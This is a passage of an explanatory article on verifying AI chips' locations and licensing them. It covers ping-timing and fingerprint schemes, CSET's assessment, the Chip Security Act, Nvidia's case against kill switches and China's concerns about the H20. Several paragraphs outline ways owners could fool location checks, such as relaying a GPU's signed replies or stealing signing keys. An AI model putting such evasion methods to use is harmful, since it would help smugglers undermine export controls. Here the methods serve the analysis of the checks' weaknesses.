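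An owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that a delayed reply would widen the range of possible locations, perhaps to the whole globe, which would be a reason to investigate.

The method works well only if the GPU signs quickly. If signing takes 20 milliseconds, the reply time shows only that the GPU is within about 3,000 km, unless the server can safely subtract the signing time. The server must also time the GPU's own reply. If it timed only the agent's messages, an agent in Singapore could pass on genuine statements from a GPU in another country, much as the TEE.fail team borrowed a GPU's attestation. Nvidia's product announcement and user guide do not mention timing the GPU's signature.

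Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a device key, because an owner may extract the key. The prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A real scheme would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and some owners would try to imitate a fingerprint.

### CSET's assessment

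The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, examined the options in its September 2026 paper *Tracking AI Chips*. The paper concludes that location verification would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that its "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention.

CSET compared the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favours a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over video inspections, mailed-in chips and inventory tools. Fleet Intelligence is partly an inventory tool, so its value as evidence depends on how well the delay measurement works. In a companion piece, CSET finds pings more cost-effective than inspections but still recommends a few inspections. Physical inspections are also the best protection against tampering,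 because an owner who can fake a chip's reply still has to show the chip to an inspector.

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". An earlier study by the Washington think tank IAPS, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or less than $10 a chip for 100,000 chips. Investigating alarms may well cost more than the software. If 0.1% of a million honestly used chips gave a false alarm each month, inspectors would have 1,000 leads a month to deal with, though one visit could settle many of them.

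Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A timing error of a fifth of a millisecond is enough to shift the result that far. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

An accurate location may also reveal little about who benefits from a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection that location checks can't resolve. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the US government is trying to deal with remote use separately, through a rule it announced on 16 November.

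CSET proposes that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A single body would also keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. Nvidia sells the chips and also runs Fleet Intelligence, the service that checks them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification. Advanced AI chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Companies could verify location through facility inspections, their own attestations or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Under the strictest option, a GPU would signal its location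 when it comes online. As of 12 November 2026, the Act was one of three chip security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act and a former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the measures with Nvidia's representatives in private, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

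Foster's account gives only one side of a private conversation, but Nvidia has since made a location tool compulsory for some customers. That makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible. Calling them "untested" is fairer if it means untested against owners who actively try to deceive the system.

A clause of the Act, quoted in the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring a kill switch, a control that lets someone other than the owner disable a chip. A company could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law. Supporters nonetheless say the Act has nothing to do with kill switches, and CAIS Action Fund claims that it "explicitly forbids" them, which the quoted clause does not do.

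### Different keys for location and licensing

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* distinguishes between knowing where chips are and limiting what they can do. The two tasks depend on different keys:

| | Verifying location | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Essential key | A device key in each chip | The authoriser's signing key |
| What a thief can do with it | Make one chip appear to be somewhere else | License every chip that trusts the key |
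| If the servers fail | Reports stop, and the chips keep running | Chips stop when their licences run out |
| If the owner stops cooperating | Inspectors have a lead | The chip stops |

The key that Nvidia uses to vouch for each GPU's device key in a location scheme would also be worth stealing. A thief could use it to make nonexistent GPUs appear to be in permitted places, though a register of the public keys of all the GPUs Nvidia has made would expose the fakes. The stolen key could not be used to disable chips, so Nvidia's argument about disablement applies mainly to licensing.

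### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia objected to kill switches in August 2025, after some commentators and policymakers had suggested putting them in exported chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way past a device's security. Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in and create other vulnerabilities.

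The strongest part of the argument is that a kill switch would create a single point of failure. To be useful, the switch has to work on every chip, so hospitals, banks and research laboratories would all depend on the same few keys and circuits. Someone who stole the controlling key, bribed an insider or took over the responsible government office could stop all the chips at once. Owners could not remove the switch, and if it were in the silicon, Nvidia could not repair it. If a million accelerators rent for $2 an hour each, a one-day shutdown would cost $48 million in lost rent alone. An attacker could also collect a ransom just by threatening a shutdown.

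The US government's Clipper chip of 1993 is a useful precedent. It encrypted phone calls and attached data that let officials decrypt them with a key split between two agencies. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that the chip's check on this data was only 16 bits long, so a user could get false data past it after about 65,000 tries. The calls would still be encrypted, but officials could no longer decrypt them. Splitting the key did not prevent this because the weakness was in the chip.

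Nvidia's customers already depend on one company's keys. Someone who stole the firmware-signing key, or a government that could give Nvidia orders, could produce an update that disables Nvidia's GPUs. But owners can refuse the update and keep using their GPUs. A licensing scheme would give the authoriser more power, because an owner who refuses to cooperate eventually loses the use of the chip.

Nvidia also said there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. This is true, but it doesn't apply to a licence check that the maker documents and every buyer knows about. The danger of a single point of failure remains even if the check is public.

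### China's questions about the H20

China, as a buyer, raised the same fear. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. According to Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator cited claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied having any backdoors. When it previewed Fleet Intelligence that December, it repeated that its GPUs contain no kill switches or tracking hardware.

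According to The Standard, American calls for location verification led to the questioning, so even a scheme that cannot disable a chip may cost Nvidia sales. An American hospital mainly has to worry that someone will steal the authoriser's key. The operators of a Chinese data centre may worry about what the authoriser itself will do, and better key storage would not remove that concern.

A reader commenting on the Schneier post points out that a Chinese server farm could block remote connections. A control that relies on those connections would then either do nothing or disable the chip entirely.

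### Licences that lapse and keys that several parties hold

Supporters of licensing prefer permission that expires to a remote kill switch. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) proposed time-limited licences and circuitry that proves a chip's location. Expiring licences partly answer the objection that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Someone who stole the key to a kill switch could stop every connected chip within seconds. A stolen licence-signing key could only be used to let more chips run, so an attacker who wanted to stop chips would have to keep the signing service down until their licences ran out. Licences lasting weeks would give the authoriser time to switch to a backup.

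An expiring licence does not protect a chip's owner if the authoriser refuses to renew it. Shared control protects owners better, for example by letting any one of several states renew a licence, as in the flexHEG treaty study. Foster also called for international cooperation on GPU licensing. China might accept chips that its own government could license, but the United States could then no longer use licences to enforce its export controls on China.

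Another reply is to publish the chip's design so that outside experts can search it for hidden controls. Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, so customers can see what the agent collects, but they can't learn from it what the GPU's own firmware can do. Even with a fully open chip, a buyer would need some assurance that the factory had built the published design and added nothing to it.

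In 2025, Foster planned a bill that would track chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. Foster now plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, Newsroom America reports. Nvidia therefore has some reason to see location checks as a step towards licensing, although Congress would have to pass a licensing requirement separately. For chips already sold, regulators would have to enforce a licensing law through paperwork and inspections, or through a firmware update like the one Petrie proposed.
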